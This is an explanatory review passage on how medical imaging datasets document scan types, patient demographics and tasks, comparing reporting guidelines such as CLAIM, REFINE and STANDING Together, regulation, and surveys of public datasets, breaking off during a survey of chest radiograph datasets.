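# Reporting the diversity of medical imaging datasets: scan types, patients and tasks

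## What a medical imaging dataset records

A medical imaging dataset is a collection of scans, such as radiographs, CT, MRI and ultrasound, that researchers have copied from hospital archives and organised for study. Most also include other information, such as a radiologist's report, a list of diagnoses, an outline around a tumour, or the patient's age and sex. Researchers now use these datasets mainly to train and test machine-learning models that analyse scans. MIMIC-CXR, one of the largest public examples, contains 377,110 chest radiographs from 65,379 patients, all seen at one emergency department in Boston.

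Two datasets of equal size can contain very different scans. One might consist of brain MRI from elderly patients on a single machine, the other of every kind of scan a large hospital makes in a year. A diversity parameter is any property of the scans, patients or tasks whose spread can be reported. How well the spread is reported is separate from how wide it is, since a narrow dataset can be described perfectly and a dataset that covers patients of every age can have no record of their ages. Whether a model trained on the data works well is also a separate question.

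### From the scanner to the download

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman arrives at that Boston emergency department in 2014, breathless and too weak to stand. A radiographer brings a portable machine to her bed and takes one chest radiograph from the front. The department would probably have taken two views if she had been able to stand, so some information is already missing. Nobody records in the image file how ill she was, though the use of a portable machine is a hint.

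The imaging machine writes a DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) file, the format that hospitals use worldwide. The file holds the pixels and a header, a long list of numbered fields about the patient, the machine and its settings. Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data*, warn that radiographs often carry the wrong code for the view or for the left or right side, and may need to be checked by hand. The patient's other diagnoses, such as diabetes or heart failure, are mostly in the hospital's health record, which does not accompany the image.

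Before release the hospital has to remove whatever could identify her. The DICOM standard sets out a default action for each field that poses a risk, plus options that relax the default. The defaults in DICOM (2026) fall heavily on the fields that describe diversity:

| Parameter | Header field | Default action | Option that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Patient's Age | Remove | Retain Patient Characteristics |
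| Sex | Patient's Sex | Blank or dummy value | Retain Patient Characteristics |
| Gender identity | Gender Identity Sequence | Remove | None |
| Race, ethnicity | Ethnic Groups | Remove | Retain Patient Characteristics |
| Comorbidity | Additional Patient History | Remove | Clean Descriptors (a cleaned version) |
| Sequence, plane or phase, as staff named it | Series Description | Remove | Clean Descriptors (a cleaned version) |
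| Contrast timing | Contrast/Bolus Start Time | Remove | Either option for keeping dates |
| Hospital | Institution Name | Remove, blank or dummy value | Retain Institution Identity |
| Radiographic projection | View Position | Leave alone | Not needed |
| Scanner maker, tube voltage | Manufacturer, KVP | Leave alone | Not needed |

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this default profile because it removes identifying information and preserves the technical settings that models need. It does preserve numbers such as tube voltage, but it removes the plain-language labels, so a researcher may have to work out what kind of MRI a series is from the remaining timing values. The profile also removes age, sex, height and weight by default, because someone with other information to match against them could use them to narrow down who the person could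 be (DICOM, 2026). There is an option to keep them because some analyses need them; for example, uptake values in PET scans depend on body weight.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) report in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* that they kept cleaned descriptions and shifted dates, but did not take the option to keep patient characteristics. A patient's first admission therefore moves to a year between 2100 and 2200, which preserves the intervals between scans but not the season or the day of the week. Software blacked out any text in the pixels that looked like a name or date. The team also cut the section of each report that held clinical information from the health record, so the reason for a scan can disappear too. In datasets of head scans, curators erase the face because it can be rebuilt from MRI or CT.

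Next, the images need labels for a model to learn from. When there are hundreds of thousands of images, software usually extracts the labels from the reports. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, re-released a large chest radiograph dataset from Stanford in which each finding has one of four states. For pneumonia, 2.7% of the training images are positive, 8.4% are uncertain and 1.3% are negative; for the remaining 87.6%, the report does not mention it. Most models need a yes-or-no label. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) counts everything except "positive" as negative, whereas Chambon and colleagues counted "uncertain" as positive when they tested their labels. Applied to the CheXpert Plus training images, the first rule labels 2.7% as positive for pneumonia and the second labels 11.1%.

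The labels also describe the report better than they describe the patient. Chambon and colleagues compared them with radiologists' judgements using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the software's positives that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The best score was 0.93 against radiologists who read the reports and 0.44 against radiologists who looked at the images. The second test set had only 154 cases, but its size alone can't explain such a wide gap.

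Many datasets are released as PNG, an ordinary image format with no room for a medical header. In *QICOM* (2026), a program for evaluating image quality, export to PNG keeps only the brightness range shown on the screen, in 256 or 65,536 steps, while export to NIfTI, a research format, keeps the exact CT values. Curators decide how much of the header to keep. The *Curated endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography images dataset* (2026) contains 19,018 X-ray images converted to PNG, with six header fields carried over, including sex, birth date and scanner model. *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* gives ages in five-year groups, with everyone aged 85 or older in one group. *Transforming a clinical study database into a structured database* describes an ovarian MRI collection whose patient list was deliberately shuffled so that nobody could trace a patient to a hospital, while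 the manufacturer and year were kept as a check on bias. Errors can remain after this preparation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) notes a radiograph in the public VinDr-CXR dataset with a recorded patient age of 238.

Some of the lost information can be recovered. The 2024 release of CheXpert added the reports, up to 47 header fields per image and eight demographic items, although insurance status is given as of February 2024 rather than the date of the scan. Even so, *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that race is unknown for 28.2% of CheXpert patients. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered demographics for MIMIC-CXR in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* by linking patients to a separate database of hospital records. They found age and sex for 94.6% of the patients they used and race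 or ethnicity for 79.0%, and they caution that patients with missing demographics may differ from the rest.

### How each parameter changes the picture

An MRI scanner can make the same tissue look bright or dark depending on the sequence, which is the pattern of radio pulses and timings it runs. On a T1-weighted image of the brain, fluid is dark and fat is bright. On a T2-weighted image, fluid is bright, and so are many diseased areas, because they tend to hold more water. Diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) is sensitive to how freely water molecules move. In a fresh stroke, cells swell and trap water, so the affected area looks bright on DWI within hours, often while the T1 image still looks normal.

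The apparent diffusion coefficient, or ADC, often appears in lists of sequences, but it is a map that a computer calculates from DWI. The scanner takes images at two or more diffusion strengths, written b, and the signal S falls as b rises:

S(b) = S(0) · e^(−b·ADC), so ADC = ln(S(0)/S(b)) / b

At a b-value of 1,000 s/mm², a diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) signal that falls to 45% of its starting value gives an apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) of about 0.0008 mm²/s, which is typical of brain tissue. In a fresh stroke, the signal might fall only to 65%, giving an ADC of about 0.0004 mm²/s. The stroke therefore appears bright on DWI and dark on the ADC map. Because both images come from one acquisition, counting them as independent sequences overstates a dataset's variety.

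The term "view" has two meanings in medical imaging. In CT and MRI, it is the plane of the slice. Axial slices cut the body crosswise, sagittal slices separate left from right, and coronal slices separate front from back. The corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the halves of the brain, is a long arch on a sagittal slice but much less obvious on an axial one. In radiography, the view is the projection, or the path of the beam. For a back-to-front (posteroanterior, PA) chest image, the patient stands with the chest against the detector, so the heart is close to it and appears near its true size. In a front-to-back (anteroposterior, AP) image, the heart is further from the detector and looks larger. A lateral image, taken from the side, shows the lung behind the heart. In MIMIC-CXR, 65.9% of the images come from examinations with PA and lateral views and 33.5% from portable AP examinations.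 Portable machines are used for patients who cannot stand, so the projection also gives some indication of how sick the patient is.

Contrast phase matters most in CT and MRI of the abdomen. Radiographers inject an agent that makes blood appear bright, then scan at set times. A typical liver cancer is brighter than the surrounding liver in the arterial phase, about half a minute after the injection, and darker in the venous or delayed phase some minutes later. Training data from only one phase contains half of this pattern. Archives usually store the phases as separate series, as Nikolov and colleagues describe. The series description and injection time would distinguish them most directly, but default de-identification deletes both fields.

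Scanner and site are harder to picture because each covers many things. A lower X-ray tube voltage increases the contrast between bone and soft tissue, and a stronger MRI magnet gives a less grainy image. Hospitals differ in their machines, protocols, patients and ways of writing reports, and "site" stands for all of these.

Age is the most visible patient characteristic. Children's bones have open growth plates, while older people have thinner bones, calcified arteries and smaller brains. Sex is also visible. For example, breast tissue casts a soft shadow over the lower lungs on a chest radiograph. Gender is a person's own sense of identity, and DICOM (2025) has separate fields for sex, gender and clinical guidance based on such things as hormone tests or which organs a patient has. In *In the Picture*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) observe that many datasets do not document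 whether they collected sex or gender, or use the words interchangeably. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) found that the documentation of the records behind MIMIC defines sex as "genotypical sex" but does not mention any genotyping.

Race and ethnicity are social categories, usually self-reported, and DICOM records both in one field. Skin colour visibly changes a photograph of a mole, but the effect of race on a radiograph is much harder for a human reader to see. Race may matter more there through associated factors, such as which diseases are common in a group, which hospital its members attend and how early they get a scan. A patient's other illnesses, or comorbidities, often change the image directly. For example, emphysema flattens the diaphragm, and a pacemaker hides part of the lung.

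The task depends more on the labels than on the image. The same chest CT can be used for diagnosis (is there a nodule?), segmentation (where is its edge?), report generation, retrieval of similar cases or prediction of the patient's outcome five years later, but each task needs different labels. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) notes that a dataset built for diagnosis is not necessarily fit for prognosis, which needs follow-up data that may never have been collected.

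### Training, testing and the next hospital

Developers now tend to train imaging models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large collection, often without hand-made labels. For example, a vision-language model may learn to match scans with their reports. In finetuning, the model is trained further on a smaller dataset from the domain or task of interest. The downstream task is the job the model finally does, such as detecting a collapsed lung. Each stage has its own dataset, so "the training data" can refer to two or three different datasets.

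Generalisation is how well a model performs on patients, scanners and hospitals that were absent from its training data. The usual first test uses patients held back from the same source. External validation uses data from elsewhere and is harder because of distribution shift, which is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model may also have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that occurred alongside the label in training but is unrelated to the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of chest drains. Patients being treated for a collapsed lung have them, so a model can learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have not been treated.

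Fan and colleagues trained a report-writing model on MIMIC-CXR. Its F1 score for clinical findings was 0.483 on held-out cases from that dataset, but fell to 0.202 on IU X-ray, a dataset from Indiana, and to 0.071 on 22 local examinations. They note that 22 cases are too few for a stable estimate. The IU X-ray score is based on 4,168 records, but that dataset has no public data on age, sex or race, so nobody can work out how much of that drop is due to differences between the patients.

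The common measure for models that give a yes-or-no diagnosis is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.8 means the model ranks 80% of such pairs correctly. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a hospital still has to choose the score above which it acts, and a cut-off that suits one hospital can miss cases at another even when the AUC is the same.

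### The claim

Tariq, Lahiri and colleagues (2025) propose reporting standards for medical vision-language models (VLMs) in *Restructuring of Categories and Implementation of Guidelines Essential for VLM Adoption*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They list most of the parameters above, add diversity over time and geography, and call for consistent reporting of them "to derive the generalization capabilities of pretrained or finetuned VLMs".

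That sentence contains a recommendation and a factual claim. The recommendation is that dataset makers and model developers should report the parameters, which should be judged by how much work reporting takes, how much it risks privacy and what readers can do with the result. The factual claim is that readers can infer from the reported parameters how well a model will generalise, and it could be false even if the recommendation is sound. Suppose two CT datasets each contain 500 women and 500 men, and 500 arterial and 500 venous scans. In the first, each sex is split evenly between the phases. In the second, all the women had arterial scans and all the men had venous scans. The reported totals are identical, but the second dataset has no venous scans of women.

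Tariq and colleagues offer no derivation or experiment to support the inference, and it is unclear how much they meant by "derive". Elsewhere in the paper they ask developers to test models on several data sources and compare performance across patient groups, which would be unnecessary if the parameters were enough to predict performance. They may mean only that reporting helps people decide where a model needs testing and interpret the results. If they mean that a description of the data can replace testing, the claim needs evidence that differences in these parameters predict differences in performance.

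## What guidelines and regulations ask dataset makers to document

Tariq and colleagues wrote their standards for models that go through several rounds of training. Older checklists mostly assume that a team trains a model once and then tests it, so authors can complete one without saying which round the patient statistics describe.

They sort studies into four types. A pretraining study builds a new model from paired images and text. A domain-specific finetuning study adapts an existing model to a field such as medicine. The makers of PubMedCLIP, for example, further trained CLIP, a general image-and-text model from OpenAI, on 80,000 captioned medical images. A task-specific finetuning study prepares a model for one or a few jobs, such as labelling the diseases on a chest radiograph. A prompting study gives a model instructions or example images without changing the model itself.

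These stages can involve five datasets: three for training (pretraining, domain-specific finetuning and task-specific finetuning) and two for testing (one for the domain and one for the task). Tariq and colleagues ask for a detailed description of each. If a developer pretrains a model on two million scans from forty hospitals and finetunes it on 600 scans from one hospital, pooled statistics would tell a reader almost nothing about the 600 scans, because nearly all the data comes from pretraining. Researchers who only prompt an existing model have no training data of their own, but they should still state what kind of data the model was trained on.

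Tariq and colleagues argue that any dataset that changes a model's weights should be diverse, and that authors should report this diversity consistently. For images, they give sequence (T1, T2, DWI, ADC), view (axial, sagittal, coronal) and contrast (venous, delayed) as examples. For the population, they list age, gender, race, ethnicity, skin colour and comorbidity. Their examples of tasks are image interpretation, diagnosis, prediction, report generation and retrieval. They also call diversity over time and place crucial. The image examples suit CT and MRI better than radiography because they include no projections. They also omit the arterial phase, when a typical liver cancer is brightest.

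The checklist at the end of the paper is vaguer. Authors should give statistics for each phase of training under six headings: the study population, the pairing of images with text, the data splits, preprocessing, de-identification and missing data. The checklist does not mention sequence, view or contrast phase. The nearest entry is for "patient and acquisition (if applicable) characteristics highlighting diversity", and a phrase like "multi-sequence MRI from two hospitals" would arguably satisfy it. This is a problem for the claim about generalisation, which depends on the detail, because reviewers would work from the checklist.

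Tariq and colleagues ask authors to report the number of patients as well as the number of image-text pairs, because repeat scans of one person resemble each other. (MIMIC-CXR has nearly six images per patient.) They also ask authors to report overlap between datasets. If a model learned from figures in PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, the same figures may appear in a test set built from PubMed, and the model's score will then overstate how well it generalises. Tariq and colleagues concede that strict separation is infeasible at the scale of pretraining, so they ask only that the pretraining data be kept apart from the domain test set and that the task-specific stage use a strict split.

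As an alternative to their own proposal, they also suggest, in one paragraph, extending existing guidelines to cover several stages of training. This is a strong option because they already accept that two established checklists, TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, suit the performance results of task-specific finetuning and prompting studies. Their main addition on data is a separate description for each stage, which could become one more item in an existing checklist.

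### Documenting the patients

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, offers much more detailed guidance on patients. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, present its 29 recommendations, of which 18 tell the people who create datasets what to document and 11 are for the people who use them. They cover health data of every kind, from blood tests to scans. Three of the documentation items deal with groups and attributes:

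- Item 1.2a, composition of groups. Summarise the groups in the dataset, and explain the choice of groups and the means of categorising people. Highlight any groups known to be missing, with any reasons.
- Item 1.2b, recording of attributes. Describe how and why the dataset provides individuals' attributes, and whether it does so person by person or in aggregate. Explain any coding, condensing, derivation or modification, including how and why. Highlight the proportion of entries that read "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", with reasons if possible.
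- Item 1.2c, groups at risk. Include data on relevant attributes when available, but only in aggregate if individual data could identify or endanger people, and give reasons for any that are missing. Highlight groups at risk of disparate health outcomes from structural or societal causes, considering both universal risk factors and those specific to the place of collection.

Under item 1.2b, BRAX's curators would explain why they put ages into five-year groups, and CheXpert's curators would state that race is unknown for more than a quarter of patients. A "relevant attribute" is any characteristic that may be linked to health outcomes. Alderman and colleagues avoid a fixed list, but their examples include age, sex, caste, occupation and language.

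The other 15 documentation items cover topics such as the dataset's purpose, origin and sampling, changes over time, missing data, labels and ethics. Item 1.3d comes closest to covering scan types. Under this item, curators should highlight known or potential differences between groups in how staff or machines acquired the data. According to the explanatory text, they should also provide metadata on the devices, sensors and software involved where possible. The text mentions DICOM as a suitable standard but does not name sequence, view or contrast phase.

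Item 1.3d would still apply to the earlier example of two CT datasets with identical totals, one of which had no venous scans of women. The dataset's curator would have to report this gap if they knew about it, but might never notice it if they had looked only at the totals.

The recommendations for users cover the composition of the data and the performance of the product separately. Under item 2.2b, developers should use data in which the intended patients are appropriately represented, and report any under-representation. Under item 2.2d, they should report how well the product performs for each group that might be at risk, even if the data represent the intended patients well.

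### Documenting the study

Several checklists are written for researchers reporting their studies and affect dataset makers only indirectly, since an author can't report what the curator never recorded. The most relevant to scans is CLAIM. Its current version, published in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), has 44 items. Item 13, new in this version, covers the image acquisition protocol. Its examples include the scanner's manufacturer, MRI sequence, tube current, ultrasound frequency and slice thickness. View and contrast phase are not among the examples, although authors should include "all relevant parameters" needed to reproduce the methods.

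CLAIM's item 36 asks for patients' demographic and clinical characteristics in each dataset and in each part of it, such as the training and test sets. It also asks authors to identify possible sources of bias, such as the sex distribution or underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. Other items ask how well the data match the patients the model is intended for, how the model performs in any demographic subgroups, and which subpopulations it works best and worst for.

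However, the 2024 version no longer requires authors to define the data elements that go into and come out of their model, or to link them to a reference dictionary. This saves work but makes consistent reporting harder. For example, if one hospital's "delayed" phase is three minutes after injection and another's is ten, readers would not see the difference unless the authors defined the term.

TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) covers studies of clinical prediction models, whether or not they use images. Authors who follow it should describe where their data came from and how representative the data are, and report participants' characteristics, including demographics, for each source. If they evaluate a model on new data, they should also compare those data with the development data. Readers need this comparison to identify distribution shift. TRIPOD+AI has no item on image acquisition.

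Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, cover much of the ground that Tariq and colleagues wanted a new checklist for. REFINE also has 44 items, ten of them on datasets:

| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | Name, version, access, source, licence and compliance with its terms |
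| 4.2 | One site or several, the number and type of institutions, regional or international |
| 4.3 | Ethics approval and consent |
| 4.4 | Earlier use of the dataset, and its release date |
| 4.5 | Real or synthetic data, and the proportion of each |
| 4.6 | Patient and disease characteristics, imaging modality, and gaps in subgroup coverage |
| 4.7 | Reference standard and the annotators' qualifications |
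| 4.8 | Preprocessing, and the pairing of images with reports or other images |
| 4.9 | Extent, mechanism and handling of missing data |
| 4.10 | Separation of training, finetuning, internal test and external test data |

Item 4.6 matters most for diversity. The instructions mention age distribution, sex balance, and disease types and severity, but not race or ethnicity. Authors should also look for underrepresented age groups, sex imbalance or limited geographic spread. The instructions mention sequences only under preprocessing, where authors should explain how they aligned or handled them.

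Item 4.4 includes the dataset's release date because of the risk of contamination. If a dataset was public before a model's training cutoff, the model may have been trained on the test cases. MIMIC-CXR was released in 2019, so this risk applies to any recent model tested on it. Developers of commercial models often keep their training data secret, so an author who uses such a model may be unable to check. Mese and colleagues ask authors to state when proprietary restrictions limit what they can report.

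### Which parameters the guidelines name

The next table compares the four guidelines that cover imaging or datasets in general. "Required" means the guideline explicitly asks for the parameter. "Suggested" means it gives the parameter as an example or asks for it where possible. "General" means only a broader request, such as one for acquisition details, would cover the parameter.

| Parameter | Tariq and colleagues | STANDING Together | CLAIM | REFINE |
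|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI sequence | Suggested | General | Suggested | Preprocessing only |
| View | Suggested | General | General | Absent |
| Contrast phase | Suggested | General | General | Absent |
| Scanner | General | Suggested | Suggested | Absent |
| Age | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| Sex or gender | Required (gender) | Suggested (both) | Suggested (sex) | Suggested (sex) |
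| Race or ethnicity | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Absent |
| Comorbidity | Required | General | General | General |
| Task | Suggested | Required, as the dataset's purpose | Required, as the study's goal | Required, as the intended use |
| Place | Required | Required | Suggested | Required |
| Time | Required | Required if the data span time | Suggested | Release date only |

Only Tariq and colleagues name view and contrast phase, and they do so only in the body of their paper. Under the other guidelines and regulations, a curator has to decide whether "relevant" acquisition details include them. For a liver dataset, a radiologist should recognize that they do, but the engineer who fills in the form might not.

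A guideline can also name a parameter without asking how it is distributed across the dataset. CLAIM's item 13 is meant to let another team repeat the study, and "T1- and T2-weighted MRI on Siemens scanners" would be a reasonable start on it. To judge diversity, a reader needs to know how many patients had each sequence and whether they were the same kind of patients. None of the four guidelines explicitly asks for a cross-tabulation of scan and patient parameters, though item 1.3d of STANDING Together comes closest.

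### A published card and a usability test

Alderman and colleagues do not supply a form for curators to fill in, but they point to two existing questionnaires on which they based many of their items: *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), for data of any kind, and Healthsheet (2022), its adaptation to health data. Radiology has a shorter format, the standardised cards for models and datasets on ATLAS, a free website run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). RSNA (2026) counted more than 230 cards in March.

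RSNA's *RadImageNet* (2025) is a card for a large collection of images that researchers use for pretraining. Its keywords include CT, MRI and ultrasound, body regions such as the head, neck and thorax, and conditions from thyroid nodules to torn knee ligaments. These keywords give a quick sense of the range of tasks, but a keyword such as "MR Imaging" doesn't show how many patients had an MRI or with which sequences.

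The free-text fields are more informative. The comments on RSNA's card explain that the collection consists of clinical key images, includes normal studies, and has labels taken from radiologists' interpretations. Key images are those someone selected as worth keeping, so a model trained on them gets only selected slices, whereas a radiologist would scroll through the whole scan. The ethics entry states that the data are de-identified and that no link between the patients, the data provider and the recipient was made available. This protects patients, but it also prevents outsiders from filling in missing demographics later from hospital records, as Fan and colleagues did for MIMIC-CXR.

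A well-described dataset may still be hard to use. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) describes TRAM-AI, a 14-item checklist published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. It is meant to establish whether engineers can actually work with a dataset that its owners call public. A panel of 33 experts rated 16 draft items, dropped one because it was not feasible enough, and merged another to avoid duplication.

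TRAM-AI's developers then tried it on ten public datasets. Compliance was nine out of ten for use of a trusted repository, for de-identification and for subject-level mapping, which shows which files belong to which patient. It was three out of ten for standard partition keys, which record whether a case belongs to the training or the test set, and one out of ten for automated checks that the archive is intact. We can't infer much about the thousands of other datasets from these ten.

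Two of these technical items matter for the evidence on generalisation. Without subject-level mapping, nobody can count patients or confirm that each person's scans are all on the same side of a split. Without partition keys, two teams may test on different cases from the same dataset and get scores that aren't comparable. A dataset could provide both items and still contain only scans of middle-aged men.

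### What a vote of experts can establish

The proposal by Tariq and three colleagues states their own position. Panels wrote the other guidelines, most of them using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts vote on draft items, see feedback and vote again. The voting rules differ a good deal, and they affect how much agreement "consensus" implies.

For STANDING Together, 194 people voted in the first online round, 106 in the second and 71 in a third, which concerned a single late item. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none were. At a two-day meeting in Birmingham, 26 people removed three of the 32 candidate items, leaving 29. Each item needed 70% of the votes at the meeting, and was discussed again if 10% or more abstained.

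REFINE had a stricter rule, requiring at least 75% of panellists to vote to keep an item, with or without changes. All 39 items in the first draft passed in the first round. That may be because the draft was good, or because people who join a panel on reporting tend to favour more reporting. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own study, that tired respondents accept most items without much thought.

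Many of the same people wrote these guidelines, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. CLAIM's 2024 version has seven named authors, five of whom also contributed to REFINE. One of those five, Charles Kahn, also co-wrote the paper by Tariq and colleagues. The panels were also geographically uneven. About half of REFINE's contributors came from Germany and the United States, and 68% worked mainly on AI in radiology. STANDING Together drew input from 58 countries but notes that relying on English and electronic communication will have excluded some people.

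A broad panel is good at finding things that a small team would miss. Alderman and colleagues began with funding to address race and ethnicity, and widened the scope as it became clear that the attributes that matter vary between cultures. A panel can also judge whether an item is clear and whether curators could realistically comply. However, even a unanimous vote can't show that the items predict anything. The panellists voted on whether authors and curators should report, for example, a dataset's sex balance, but they did not estimate how much a model's AUC would fall at a hospital with a different balance.

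Two readers may also disagree about whether a paper complies with a guideline. Koçak and Köse reviewed published assessments of adherence to CLAIM and found that the most common criticisms were that some items did not fit every type of study and that judging whether authors had fulfilled an item was subjective. Mese and colleagues did not test REFINE with outside users before its release, so its reliability in practice is unknown.

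### Privacy, categories and cost

The more a dataset records about its patients, the easier it is to identify one of them. Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries information about sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. They ask curators to assess the risk, document the assessment and publish only aggregate figures where individual data would be dangerous.

That compromise is sensible, but it loses a lot of information. If a curator publishes only the share of patients in each ethnic group, a developer can see the dataset's ethnic makeup but can't test the model on each group, because nothing links a patient's ethnicity to the scan. Aggregate totals also hide combinations, as in the CT example. A full cross-tabulation would show them, but a cell with one patient may identify that patient, so curators would have to merge or suppress small cells. These cells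 often represent the rare groups that readers most need to know about.

Tariq and colleagues' recommendations contain the same conflict, which they don't discuss. They want datasets to document comorbidity, but they also want anonymisation to cover features visible in the images, including faces, pacemakers and unusual anatomy. A pacemaker is evidence of a comorbidity, so removing it from the image protects the patient's privacy but makes the dataset less like the scans a model will process in a hospital.

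A second objection is that racial and ethnic categories are too unstable to be worth recording. Countries define them differently, and a category such as "other" can contain people with little in common. Alderman and colleagues accept most of this. They recommend that people report their own attributes wherever possible, and that curators explain the categories, keep the original entries alongside any merged ones, and use local concepts such as tribe or caste where those fit better. They also warn developers that a link between race and disease often reflects deprivation or discrimination, and ask them to justify any use of race in a model.

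This advice makes each dataset more accurately documented but doesn't make datasets easier to compare. If a Brazilian curator and an American one both follow it, their categories may well be impossible to match. Tariq and colleagues ask for consistent reporting but don't offer a scheme of categories that would produce it. Mismatched categories are a small problem for age, and a standard vocabulary could solve the problem for sequence or contrast phase. There may be no solution for race, in which case readers should be suspicious of comparisons between countries.

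The third objection is that documentation takes time and money. Alderman and colleagues concede this, and that small teams and individual researchers may struggle to find either, so they call on funders to pay for the work. They also let curators leave a recommendation unmet if they explain why, and ask readers to treat openness about gaps as a strength. This is generous to curators, but a note that patients' ages are missing doesn't help a researcher who needs them.

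Scan parameters should take less work to document than patient attributes, which somebody has to get from the patient or the health record. Most scan parameters are already in the DICOM header, and a curator could tabulate them before de-identification removes the series descriptions and injection times. Publishing the totals would carry much less privacy risk than publishing the individual fields.

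### Legal duties

These guidelines are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator adopts them. The law applies mostly to companies that sell AI products, and it affects the makers of research datasets through those companies.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the people and the geographical setting in which the system will operate. Developers must examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps. Under the Act's annex on technical documentation, they must also provide, where relevant, datasheets that describe the training data, including their origin, scope and main characteristics.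 The Act does not mention sequence, view or contrast phase.

The Act also partly addresses the privacy objection by allowing developers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. As adopted, the rules for AI in medical devices apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. Article 10 therefore does not yet bind the makers of these devices in December 2026.

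The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on sharing health data, applies more directly to dataset makers. It creates a data quality and utility label, which will be compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and optional for others. The label includes information on documentation, technical quality, quality management processes, and coverage, such as the time period and how well the sample represents the population. Most of the rules on reusing health data for research apply from March 2029. CLAIM cites both European laws, but only in its item on de-identification, so authors who rely on it could miss the laws' data quality requirements.

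In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers explain where their data came from and how well the data represent the intended patients, and report performance in relevant subgroups. In 2021, the FDA had joined the Canadian and British regulators in issuing principles for machine learning in medical devices. One of these, as Alderman and colleagues note, is that datasets should represent the intended patient population. FDA guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach if it meets the underlying law, but reviewers can ask for more information before they clear a device.

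## Surveys of what datasets and products report

Several research groups have checked how often authors and companies report the details that the guidelines ask for. They collect documents such as dataset web pages, journal articles or regulators' summaries, decide what qualifies as reporting a parameter, and count the documents that qualify. These counts show what an outsider can find out about the data. They are weaker evidence about the data themselves, which may be more varied than the documents show.

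A survey's results depend heavily on what it counts as reporting. If a paper gives only a mean age of 61, one reviewer will record that it reports age, while another who requires the number of patients in each age group will record that it doesn't.

### Large public datasets

In *Project Imaging-X*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest catalogue, with more than 1,000 open-access datasets released between 2000 and 2025. They searched repositories such as The Cancer Imaging Archive and the websites of recent competitions, removed duplicates, and checked landing pages and licences by hand. They sorted the datasets by dimension (2D, 3D or video), modality (such as CT or ultrasound), task and body part.

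Surveys have found that most public datasets are small and built for one narrow purpose, and that some organs and modalities have far more data than others. The number of images released each year jumped after 2012 and again after 2023, but most of the growth was in 2D images. Part of the growth comes from counting patches of pathology slides as separate images. The slides are so large that researchers cut each one into many patches, so a huge image count may represent few patients.

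Tang and colleagues mostly describe what the datasets contain. Anyone who opens a dataset can see whether it holds CT or ultrasound, but can learn the patients' race only if the makers recorded it. Tang and colleagues also use broad categories, so a set of T1-weighted brain scans and a set with four sequences per patient both count as MRI. CT-RATE, one of the biggest 3D collections they mention, has 25,692 chest CT scans from 21,304 patients, all without contrast. Its makers documented this clearly, but the dataset still has no diversity of contrast phase.

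*Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful list of the patient characteristics that large datasets report. It covers 24 datasets used for foundation models, each with at least 10,000 images. Twelve report no demographic details. The other twelve all report age, ten of them also report sex, and four report race.

Demographic reporting looks worse if we count images instead of datasets. The twelve datasets with no demographics hold 60% of the images, and another 35% are in two datasets that report only age. Datasets that report sex hold about 4% of the images, and those that report race hold about 2%. These shares are rough, because the rows of the table add up to 79.6 million images while the text of the paper gives 74.2 million, and some images probably appear in more than one collection. These problems are too small to explain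 the pattern. The biggest collections tend to come from sources with no patient list. For example, PMC-15M consists of 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers, and the captions may not give the patient's age or sex.

The table can also make reporting look better than it is. It lists CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as reporting race, but many of CheXpert's race entries are unknown, and researchers using MIMIC-CXR have to get race from separate hospital records. It lists ISIC, a large archive of skin images, as reporting age and sex, but the table has no category for skin colour, which is probably the characteristic that matters most for that archive.

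### Chest, eye and COVID-19 datasets

Reviews of a single specialty can look at each dataset more closely. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 23 public chest radiograph datasets they found on 1 February 2021 in repositories including Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data. They recorded whether each dataset gave age, sex, race or ethnicity, and insurance status, checking separately for totals and for individual images. The distinction matters because totals alone don't allow tests on each group.

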